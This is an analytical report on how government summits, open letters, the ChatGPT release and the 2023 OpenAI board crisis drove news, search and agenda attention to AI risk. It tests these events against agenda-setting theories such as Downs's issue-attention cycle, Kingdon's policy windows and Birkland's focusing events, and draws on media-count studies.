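# Scheduled Events and Sudden Shocks as Drivers of Attention to AI Risk

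## The events compared and how attention to them is measured

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including misuse by criminals or governments, accidents, loss of human control over the systems and, in the extreme case, human extinction. Attention to it rises and falls around events rather than growing steadily. Some events have dates known months ahead, such as government summits and the annual scientific reports that followed them. Others are unexpected, such as the release of ChatGPT or the 2026 resignations and incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Governments can plan only the first kind, so it matters for the politics of AI whether scheduled events can hold attention by themselves.

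Four events, all within twelve months, opened the debate.

### What happened in 2022 and 2023

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released its conversational chatbot, ChatGPT, as a free research preview and asked users to report its faults. One million people signed up in about a week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Risk was secondary in the announcement. Under limitations, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT gave plausible but wrong answers, that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and that the company's filter for unsafe content would miss some cases. The company also described its efforts to reduce harmful and untruthful answers, and asked for feedback that would help it "uncover and understand novel risks". The announcement did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

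Six months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed.

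The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Countries agreed to a joint declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 participating countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union. The participants recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

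On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the summit closed, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which backed OpenAI, and Altman returned late on 21 November (already 22 November in much of the world). The board did not mention danger, but it did restate OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, benefits humanity. Reuters, in a story carried by RNZ (2023), then cited two unnamed people who said that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally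 about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

### Are these focusing events?

Political scientists have a term for an event that pushes a problem in front of government. John Kingdon introduced "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington, and used it loosely. A disaster counted, but so did a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland gave the term a tighter meaning in a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, *After Disaster* (1997). DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote that definition in full, and Birkland is one of the four co-authors. It has five parts:

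- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest".
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

Birkland calls such an event a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, describes two cases from the European Council, the regular meeting of the EU's heads of state and government. The leaders issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but passed over the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed or affected more than five times as many people.

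An event can also fail the definition and still dominate the news for a year. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 fails on three counts because, from the standpoint of US policymakers, it was not sudden, it was global, and officials knew about it before the public did. Yet the New York Times and Congress gave it far more attention than SARS or Ebola. The definition is therefore useful for sorting events, but it doesn't predict how much attention they will get.

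The Bletchley summit was not sudden. Prime minister Rishi Sunak first set out the plan in June 2023, according to Global Government Forum's *UK to host global AI safety summit* (2023). The UK government announced the exact dates on 24 August, about ten weeks ahead, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.

The other three events surprised the public, but Birkland's idea of a focusing event involves more than surprise. In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he adds that the main actors do not control a focusing event and cannot gain an advantage by planning it, as they could with a protest rally. That rules out the extinction statement, which was much closer to a rally than to an accident. The Center for AI Safety first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and from there it reached the AI companies,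 where some employees signed it. The text was so short because, as the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose, a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The stated aim in the preamble was to "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

The launch of ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI picked the date, so a major actor controlled the event, but a free preview with a feedback contest and a top prize of $500 in credits does not look like a campaign to put AI risk on the agenda. The board crisis is the clearest case of a sudden event. According to OpenAI's published summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted on a shortened timetable, "without advance notice to key stakeholders", and did not expect to destabilise the company.

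How rare an event is depends on which events it is grouped with. Companies release new models often, and OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT. In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a different open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. Bletchley was the first summit of its kind, but the participants had already agreed to meet again in 2024. The firing of a leading AI company's head by its board, followed by that person's return within five days, is rare however it is grouped.

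The fit is worst on harm, since ChatGPT did no evident harm on its release. It arguably revealed the possibility of harm, because anyone with a browser could now see what such a system could do, and Roose traced the growing worry of early 2023 to recent advances in this type of system. But people had to infer the danger. Birkland's own cases suggest that visible damage matters. The damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill legislation, whereas the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results in a debate that was already polarised. To the extent that the comparison is useful, the AI events of 2022 and 2023 resemble Three Mile Island, but with less physical damage.

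The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration warned of harm but revealed none. The news in May 2023 was who had signed the extinction statement. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington quoted in CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), was among the critics. She thought the executives were raising the fear of extinction to distract from the data theft, energy use and bias of the systems they already sold.

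The board crisis did plenty of harm to OpenAI, but the evidence that has come out since mostly suggests that it was not about AI risk. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Helen Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern in Altman's honesty and candour, and his resistance to board oversight. That resistance could still connect the crisis to AI risk. The board's job was to hold the company to its mission, and if its members could not remove a chief executive who resisted them, this is some evidence of how well companies can govern dangerous technology.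 But this is an inference, and readers in November 2023 had to make it without the board's help.

The results on the remaining two criteria are mixed. Birkland accepts an organisation as a "place", so the board crisis has a definite one. Extinction does not, because it would affect everyone, and COVID-19 also failed this criterion. Policymakers and the public probably learned of ChatGPT at about the same time, and the same goes for Altman's dismissal. This is only roughly true of the extinction statement, since Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had met President Biden earlier that May to discuss regulation. It is clearly not true of the Bletchley summit, which diplomats had spent months preparing.

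None of the four passes, then. The board crisis comes nearest, and its subject was the management of a company.

### From scheduled to sudden

Somebody chose the date of each of the four events, so they do not divide neatly into scheduled and sudden. Even Altman's dismissal followed what the board called "a deliberative review process". The events differ in how many people knew the date beforehand and in how much control the people who chose it had over what came next.

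It is better to treat "scheduled" and "sudden" as the ends of a scale. A scheduled event has a date that is public well in advance. A sudden event has a date that the public, the press and policymakers did not expect. An unannounced release falls between the two, because its organisers choose the date but do not publish it.

| Event | Who knew the date beforehand | Place on the scale | Link to AI risk |
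|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 1–2 November 2023 | Everyone, about ten weeks ahead | Scheduled | Stated purpose |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | The organisers and people they told | Unannounced release | Stated purpose, extinction only |
| ChatGPT release, 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Between unannounced release and sudden | Stated limitations and a request for feedback on risks; the rest by inference |
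| OpenAI board crisis, 17–22 November 2023 | Four directors and people they told | Sudden | By inference |

This report places ChatGPT's release closer to the sudden shocks because attention to AI risk was a by-product of the release, whereas it was the purpose of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. This placement is debatable, since by date alone the release belongs beside the statement.

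The last column shows a problem for any comparison, because the two events at the scheduled end were openly about AI risk and the two at the sudden end were mainly about something else. If ChatGPT drew more attention than Bletchley, the reason could be surprise, or simply that a million people wanted to try a chatbot. The events are also not independent of one another. Sunak proposed the summit within weeks of the extinction statement, at a time of growing concern, and it is hard to imagine him doing so if ChatGPT had flopped.

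### Four ways to count attention

Researchers usually use one of four proxies for attention: news volume, search interest, survey answers or time on government agendas. Each can give a curve over time with a baseline (the level between peaks), a peak, and a half-life (the time attention above the baseline takes to fall by half). If newspapers run 20 stories a day on a subject in quiet weeks and 100 at the peak, the half-life is the time coverage takes to fall from 100 to 60.

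Overlap between events distorts such attention curves. Birkland looks for a disaster's effects over the following two years. A two-year window starting with ChatGPT's release also contains the other three events, and the fifteen days between Bletchley and the board crisis may be too short for attention to return to a baseline.

**News volume** is the number or share of news items on a subject in a given period. DeLeo and colleagues counted New York Times stories, quarter by quarter from 1995 to August 2020, that had terms such as "Ebola" or "swine flu" in the headline or opening paragraphs. This works well for diseases, which have distinctive names, but AI risk has no such name. A search for "artificial intelligence" also returns stories about product launches and share prices, while a search for "extinction" misses stories about fraud or cyberattacks. A count also leaves out what the stories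 say, a limitation Birkland acknowledges in the 1997 models, which measured the size of the agenda around a disaster but not the content of the discussion. An article that endorses the extinction statement counts the same as one built around Bender's reply. News volume also doesn't measure what people read.

**Search interest** is the Google Trends index, which sets a term's highest point in the chosen period at 100 and scales the rest to it. Unlike news volume, it measures something members of the public choose to do. But the index gives no absolute numbers, and every value depends on the peak. If a term reached 100 in 2023 and then spiked four times as high in 2026, the 2023 peak would drop to 25, though nobody had searched any less in 2023. The index also doesn't show why people search. Most people who type "ChatGPT" presumably want to use it, and a researcher who counts those searches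 as worry will greatly overestimate how much the release raised concern.

**Survey answers** come closest to what people think, provided worry and salience are kept separate. Worry is the concern about AI that respondents report, and salience is how important they rank AI against other issues. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll measuring worry, in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The same people might have put AI below prices, health care and crime if asked to rank the issues, and politicians tend to respond to the ranking. Pollsters can survey people the week before and the week after a scheduled event, but a sudden event has a baseline only if someone happened to be polling beforehand.

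**Time on government agendas** covers mentions in parliamentary records, hearings, and items at leaders' meetings. DeLeo and colleagues used entries in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor of the US Congress, and grouped them by quarter because Congress takes recesses. The measure is useful because agenda space is scarce. The European Council has held only about four to seven formal and informal meetings a year since the mid-1990s, so an item that gets on its agenda displaces another. But results depend on which body is studied. Alexandrova notes that after the Haitian earthquake, the EU's foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting, while the heads of government devoted their next summit entirely to the Greek debt crisis. Private contacts, such as chief executives meeting at the White House, mostly leave no trace in these records.

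Measuring attention by government time creates a worse problem when comparing summits with shocks, because a summit is itself government time. The Bletchley summit counts by definition, since 28 governments sent people to it, and it would have counted even without press coverage. The time those governments gave to AI risk in months without a summit is a more informative measure.

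## What theories of attention predict

Political scientists and sociologists have long studied how attention to a subject changes between major events, though their work concerned pollution, oil spills and parliamentary debates rather than AI. They disagree about how much scheduled events can steer attention. Each of their theories makes predictions that counts of news stories, searches or government business could disprove.

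### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a domestic problem in the United States follows a cycle that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. At first the problem exists, and may already alarm some experts, but the public doesn't notice it. Then a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings "alarmed discovery" and a euphoric belief that society can solve the problem soon if it makes the effort. In the third stage, people realize that a solution would be expensive and would also require sacrifices from those who benefit from the current situation, such as the millions of drivers whose cars cause smog. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some suppress the thought because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By this time a newer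 problem is usually going through its own alarmed discovery. The old problem ends up in a "twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs did not expect every problem to go through this cycle. The ones that do tend to hurt only a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI risk fits the first two conditions fairly well, since serious harm from AI has reached few people so far, while the companies that build the systems and the people who use them benefit every day. It fits the third less well, because new models keep arriving and give reporters something to write about. In Downs's cases, conditions were also usually far worse before the public noticed them than after. AI systems, by contrast, become more capable every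 year, so people could get bored with AI risk while the risk grows.

The end of Downs's cycle matters most for scheduled events. While interest is high, governments may create institutions, programmes and policies, and these almost always outlive the public's interest. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created early in the War on Poverty and still existed in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central public issue. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore almost always get more attention on average than problems the public has yet to discover. If this holds for AI risk, coverage should fall after every peak but settle at a higher level than before. As people get bored, each summit in a series should also draw less coverage than the last, unless something new happens there.

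Downs relied on impressions, not data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on the structure of the US government. They recorded 2,071 changes in federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, including new agencies, mergers and abolitions, and sorted them by decade and policy area. Activity did come in bursts, at different times for different subjects. In five areas whose peak they dated to the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

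Individual areas vary a lot around that average. Defence went from 13 changes in the 1930s to 250 in the 1940s and never fell below 29 a decade afterwards, though the Cold War may explain this better than any after-effect of the peak. Transportation barely rose, from about 20 changes in each of the three decades before its peak to 22 in the decade after. Education fits the group poorly because its busiest decade in the paper's data was the 1970s, the last one covered. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, had 16 changes in the 1930s and then 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after the peak. The baseline often rises after a peak, but not always, and a count of reorganisations is only indirect evidence about the attention of voters or reporters.

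Peters and Hogwood also suggest why government activity might persist. When an issue first comes up, its advocates have to establish that it is the government's business. Once a programme exists, they no longer have to make that case, and the programme has staff and clients with something to lose. Much of the later activity rebuilds what already exists. In commerce policy, 76 percent of the changes in the 1940s replaced existing organisations with new ones, compared with 38 percent in the 1930s.

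Downs explained the decline mainly by how people come to feel about a problem. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put more weight on the scarcity of attention. Each public arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a finite "carrying capacity", and problems compete for the space and need sustained drama to keep it. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another, as when a news story leads to a hearing and the hearing to more stories. Geels and Penna, in a 2015 passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting ranking. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep promoting them, and the majority stay on the margins.

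A regular summit or report could plausibly hold AI risk in the middle group, since it gives those professionals an occasion to meet and something to publish, but it seems less likely to create a celebrity. Scarce space also implies that an event's coverage depends on what else happens that week. Organisers fix the date of a summit months ahead, without knowing what other news it will compete with. The Bletchley summit, for example, opened 25 days after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. If the theory is right, a summit in a crowded week should get less coverage than one of similar weight in a quiet week. An annual report would also be expected to get less coverage than either, because it has little drama.

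### Windows that open on schedule

John Kingdon's theory gives more weight to scheduled events. It describes policymaking as three mostly independent streams: problems, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Action becomes likely during a policy window, a short period when the politics are favourable and someone can join a problem to a solution. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. Some windows open "quite predictably", for instance when a law comes up for renewal, and others "quite unpredictably", as when an airliner crashes.

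Kingdon based this on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested it on mentions of six issues in Canada's House of Commons from 1977 to 1992, totalled for each of 183 periods of 30 days. The issues were Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, capital punishment, acid rain and the nuclear industry. Howlett distinguished four kinds of window and devised a test for each.

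| Kind of window | What opens it | Test | Result in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled procedure, such as a budget | Do mentions rise with budgets, elections and similar dates? | Yes for all six issues, though often weakly |
| Spillover | A related issue already under debate | Do mentions of related issues rise together? | Strongly for Native affairs and the constitution (correlation 0.52), weakly for acid rain and nuclear power (0.10), not for drugs and capital punishment |
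| Discretionary | A politician's decision to take up a current concern | Do mentions follow press coverage, crime or unemployment? | Clearly for capital punishment, two months behind the press (0.34); to some extent for drugs, behind the crime rate |
| Random | A crisis or accident | Do mentions fluctuate without any cycle? | No, all six issues had cycles |

Howlett concluded that the more institutionalised a type of policy window is, the more often it occurs, and that random windows are rare. This seems encouraging for anyone who hopes to use scheduled events to sustain attention to AI risk.

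First ministers' conferences, at which Canada's prime minister meets the heads of the provincial governments, are the dates in the study that most resemble an AI summit. Mentions of the constitution, which Canada's governments were negotiating for much of this period, rose in the same 30 days as a conference, with a correlation of 0.27. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.14 for drugs, Native affairs and capital punishment, and about 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, for acid rain and nuclear power. The conferences thus seem to have increased debate mainly on the subject the leaders had to settle. Even there the effect was modest, accounting for only about 7 percent of the variation between periods. The test covers only the 30-day period of the conference, so it can't show whether members of parliament were still discussing the constitution three months later.

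The finding on random windows is much weaker than it looks. Howlett tested for them by checking whether each series resembled "white noise", a pattern with no cycles of any length. But parliaments take recesses, and a count that includes recesses will rise and fall with the sitting calendar whatever the members talk about. I would expect recesses alone to produce annual and semi-annual cycles like those found for acid rain. If attention takes weeks to fade, even random shocks would not produce white noise, because busy months would tend to follow busy months. The nuclear series spans the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, yet Howlett does not test whether mentions jumped after either of them. Howlett asks readers to interpret the results with some care because there were only six cases. I would go further and say that the study provides almost no evidence about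 the effect of sudden events.

Routine windows could outnumber shocks ten to one and still account for a small part of the total attention an issue gets. For AI, the Canadian results imply that mentions in a parliament should rise slightly in the month of a summit, with the largest rise in countries that have something to decide at the meeting.

The strongest theoretical argument that scheduled events drive attention comes from laws that expire. *Problem Solving and Policy Focal Points* (Adler and Wilkerson 2013) begins with a remark that a Senate committee staffer made to Kingdon, "Nine out of ten times, we're occupied with expiring legislation." A permanent law stays in force if Congress ignores it, but when a temporary law lapses, the programme it authorises loses its legal basis and everyone who depends on the programme will complain. The subject therefore comes back on a fixed date,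 whether or not it has been in the news.

Such dates may matter more than they used to. According to *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013), which includes that chapter, Congress passed about 750 laws per term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, while pages enacted per term rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000. With fewer, longer laws, an issue without its own bill depends more on being included in one that has to pass.

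If governments skip a summit, or change its subject from safety to investment, no programme ends and no agency loses its authority, as can happen when a law expires. The same is true if they ignore an annual scientific report that they don't have to answer. Expiring laws are therefore evidence that scheduled events draw attention when there is a penalty for inaction, and a summit series has at most a mild one, such as embarrassment for the next host. The theory predicts that attention to AI risk will return reliably where a law, a budget line or a mandate runs out, and less reliably where the only thing scheduled is a meeting. One objection is that legislators can extend an expiring law for a few months with hardly any debate, so an expiry date may only force them to decide to postpone the issue.

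### Who controls the story

The theories so far concern how much attention an issue gets. Two others concern who gets to say what the event was about.

In *News as Purposive Behavior* (1974), the sociologists Harvey Molotch and Marilyn Lester sorted news by whether somebody intended the event and whether the people responsible for it also publicised it. Both are true of a routine event: a minister gives a speech and the ministry invites the press. An accident is unintended and publicised by others, as with the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. A scandal starts with a deliberate act that someone else makes public against the wishes of those responsible. A rarer category, serendipity, covers unplanned events that the people responsible pass off as planned. Most news is routine, and it favours officials and companies, who have regular access to reporters. Accidents and scandals matter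 because they let the public see things that powerful people would have kept to themselves.

By this classification, the Bletchley summit was a routine event. The British government chose the place, the date and the guests, and the participating countries agreed on the text that reporters would quote. The extinction statement was also routine, although a small non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, organised it. The center lacked a government's standing with the press, so it relied on the standing of its signatories.

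The board crisis changed category as it unfolded. The directors fired Sam Altman deliberately and announced it themselves, so on the Friday it was a routine event. By the following week employees, investors and anonymous sources were telling the story, and the directors had lost control of it. Resignations are similarly ambiguous. When an employee leaves an AI company and publishes the reasons, the departure is a routine event from the employee's point of view and a scandal from the company's.

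A researcher could check this by counting whom the articles quote. In coverage of a summit, the hosts and participants should supply most of the quotations and largely set the topics. After an accident or a scandal, critics, former employees and independent experts should have a larger share. Coverage of sudden events also seems likely to have a longer half-life, because nobody has the authority to close the story and each new disclosure reopens it. This extends Molotch and Lester's argument, and they did not measure it.

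The historian Daniel Boorstin was harsher about planned news. Passages from his book *The Image*, collected in *Pseudo-Events & Extravagances*, define a "pseudo-event" as one that somebody has planned, planted or incited, mainly so that it will be reported. Its relation to the underlying reality is ambiguous, and much of the interest comes from that ambiguity. It is also usually meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy, like a hotel's anniversary celebration, which makes the hotel distinguished by declaring it so.

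The extinction statement has all four marks of a pseudo-event. The organisers planned it, and a 22-word sentence has little use except to be reported. Readers argued about what the executives meant by signing, which is the kind of ambiguity Boorstin described. And when hundreds of prominent people declare that a risk should be a global priority, the declaration itself helps make it one. A pseudo-event can still carry a true and sincere warning. Bletchley fits only partly, because governments negotiated there as well as posing for photographs, and some of what they agreed would have mattered even if no reporters had come.

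Boorstin believed that pseudo-events tend to drive spontaneous happenings "out of circulation", much as bad money drives out good under Gresham's law. The political science blog The Monkey Cage (2007) noted that the term had last appeared in one of the discipline's three main journals in 1984, and thought that current political scientists had largely overlooked the idea. Applied to AI, Boorstin's idea implies that a summit week brings many articles about the summit but fewer about actual harms from AI, with a small net gain. Hilgartner and Bosk's feedback between arenas suggests the opposite, that a summit gives editors a reason to run stories on AI harms that they would otherwise have held back. Counting all articles on AI risk in a summit week, not only those that mention the summit, would help to decide between these predictions.

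### Events need people who are ready to use them

An event may change news coverage without changing policy. None of the four AI events of 2022 and 2023 fully met Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and Birkland's own view of what such events can do has become more cautious. In the 2019 draft, Birkland calls the earlier theory "at best incomplete" and describes the effects of events as much more contingent than it had allowed. Events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but "they do not by themselves create new politics and policies." They need what Kingdon calls an accompaniment, which in practice means groups that already have a proposal and can present the event as proof that it is needed.

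After an event, according to Birkland, advocates try to link their solution to it while the window is open, and opponents try to delay action until the debate turns to its costs. This delay would deliberately push the issue into Downs's third stage. On bitterly contested issues, according to DeLeo and colleagues, the competing groups may flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. School shootings in the United States get a lot of space on the agenda this way but seldom lead to changes in the law.

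DeLeo and colleagues also cite research which found that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, but that experience accumulated over several events does. This suggests that summits and shocks may work together instead of competing. Scheduled meetings and reports could keep a community of officials, scientists and advocates employed, in contact and supplied with proposals, and a shock could then give them an audience. On this view, a summit that drew little coverage might still have been worth holding. If the idea is right, shocks after Bletchley should lead to more lasting changes in government than shocks of similar size before it. It would count against the idea if governments responded to later incidents with new bodies and new proposals from people who had no part in the summits.

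### A worked example

The theories differ on whether baseline attention rises after an event. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Suppose an event adds h articles a day to the baseline at its peak, and this addition halves every T days. After t days the addition is h·2^(−t/T). Integrating this from the peak onward gives a total of hT/ln 2, or about 1.44hT, extra articles. Doubling either the peak height or the half-life therefore doubles the total.

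| Invented case | Extra articles a day at the peak (h) | Half-life (T) | Total extra articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 100 | 4 days | about 577 |
| Sudden shock | 500 | 14 days | about 10,100 |
| Lasting rise in the baseline | 2 | does not fade | 730 a year |

The shock draws 17.5 times as much total attention as a summit because its peak is five times as high and its half-life is 3.5 times as long. To match one such shock a year, governments would have to hold such summits about every three weeks.

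But two extra articles a day, which no reader would notice, add up to more in a year than the summit's own peak. If a summit took place every year and each one permanently raised the baseline by two articles a day, the summits' cumulative total would overtake the single shock's during the fifth year, and most of it would come from the quiet months between summits.

The result depends on the assumption that each summit raises the baseline permanently. If the two extra articles a day instead fade with a half-life of one year, each summit adds about 1,050 articles to the baseline in total over all the years that follow. The baseline then stops climbing and moves between four extra articles a day just after each summit and two just before the next. If governments abandoned the summit series, even that increase would fade within a few years.

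Downs's theory implies that shocks also raise the baseline of attention. If this shock left behind 20 extra articles a day, they would add up to 7,300 in the first year alone. Scheduled events could then generate more total attention only if institutions sustain attention better than memories do, which is roughly what the work of Downs and of Peters and Hogwood suggests. The analysis should therefore test whether scheduled events raise the baseline, by how much, and for how long. Changes in the baseline are harder to see than peaks but much more informative.

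A small change in the baseline is hard to detect. If a newspaper database had 20 stories on AI risk a day in quiet periods, and stories arrived independently, a researcher could detect a rise of two a day by comparing the 100 days before a summit with 100 days after the peak in coverage had passed. The rise would be about three times the random error. But real stories come in bursts, which makes the error larger. The researcher would also need 100 quiet days on each side of the summit, and the OpenAI board crisis came fifteen days after Bletchley.

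## Counts of news stories and online searches

If Downs was right, coverage of AI risk should jump after a dramatic event, fall as people lose interest, and settle above its old level. The last step is easiest to check in a long series from a single newspaper. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the 387,051 articles that the Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 with at least one word from a list of AI terms and at least one from a list of risk terms. These articles made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, rising especially steeply after 2022.

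Three years after the release of ChatGPT, coverage of AI risk had clearly not returned to its starting level. But an article needs only one word from each list to be counted, so a story about investment in AI that mentions a risk in passing could qualify. The Journal's coverage of AI in general presumably grew over the decade too, and separating growing concern from growing coverage would require AI-risk articles as a share of all AI articles. Shen did not need that figure, because the aim was to find out whether stocks sensitive to news about AI risk earn different returns.

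Shen also sorted the articles by type of harm, using the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that compiles risks from existing frameworks. Only four categories produced a daily series: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious actors, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The category for AI system failures, which includes loss of human control, produced none. A twenty-five-fold rise in coverage of "AI risk" may therefore include little about the dangers that led governments to meet at Bletchley.

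### The jump after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used Google to search 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites without a paywall (eight in the United States, five in Britain, five in India) for articles dated between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. After they removed duplicates and pages that did not mention AI in the text, 5,846 articles remained. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention, but the paper's monthly averages, 132 articles before the release and 842 after, give a rise of about 6.4 times.

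The true rise may have been even smaller, because Google may favour recent pages. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it matters much. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles they found came from the first six months, which would mean that Fox published around a hundred times as much about AI after the release as before it. That increase could be due to Google's search results as much as to Fox's coverage. Coverage grew a little over sixfold at Forbes, the site with the most beforehand, and about threefold at BuzzFeed.

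Ryazanov and colleagues measured talk of danger using software that labels each sentence with "semantic frames", the kinds of situation its words evoke, such as a warning or a risky situation. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Some of the second increase may be because articles mentioned AI 33 percent more often on average after the release, and so had more chances to include a danger frame.

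Before the release, the 18 sites published about 50 articles a month with a danger frame, and afterwards about 377. If the share of AI articles with that frame had stayed at 37.7 percent, the sites would have published about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the greater volume of AI stories, and one-fifth from a change in how reporters wrote about AI.

The change in content looks larger in the sentences that two annotators read by hand. They took 200 sentences with a danger frame from each half of the year and marked those in which AI was the source of the danger. That share rose from 35 to 64 percent by one annotator's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's. Fraud and abuse accounted for much of the rise. Vague or broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 30.5 percent of the sentences.

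These changes can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. The second half of the sample also contains the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the warnings about AI that followed, and the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. The warning frame grew the most, to about three times its earlier share, and open letters are a plausible reason. Ryazanov and colleagues say they do not establish what caused the changes.

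Six-month averages also don't show when the rise happened. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* gives a finer timeline from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which counted online stories in the Media Cloud database and mentions on American television through GDELT, a world news monitoring project. Newsrooms noticed ChatGPT early, but online coverage took off only in January and February 2023, about two months after the release. By then BuzzFeed had announced plans to use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft was building a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google was announcing a rival, Bard. On television, the business channels gave ChatGPT more time than the cable news channels did, and CNBC gave it the most.

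Ryazanov and colleagues saw a clear increase around the end of November, so the two accounts differ on timing. However, one counted AI and the other ChatGPT, and attention that starts to rise in December can still see most of its growth in February. The Tow Center's timeline matters for the comparison with summits because, if the peak came when competitors joined in, the release was more like the first in a series of events than like an earthquake, which has its greatest force on the first day. In that case, a half-life measured from 30 November would mean very little.

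Company announcements had been driving AI news for years. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 Reuters Institute study in which nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies usually don't disclose the dates of their announcements in advance, so much of the routine news about AI covers releases that weren't publicly scheduled.

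### What readers took from it

Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Tow Center that coverage of a new technology tends to split into utopia and catastrophe and then cool after a few months. CJR saw no sign of cooling at the six-month mark, but Dutch data covering a slightly longer period show some.

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published by major Dutch news outlets between January and October 2023. They compared each outlet only with itself, so that large newspapers would not outweigh small ones. Attention rose at first and then gradually declined, with a small net fall over the ten months. Downs would expect this decline, but the series starts a month after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how coverage compared with 2022.

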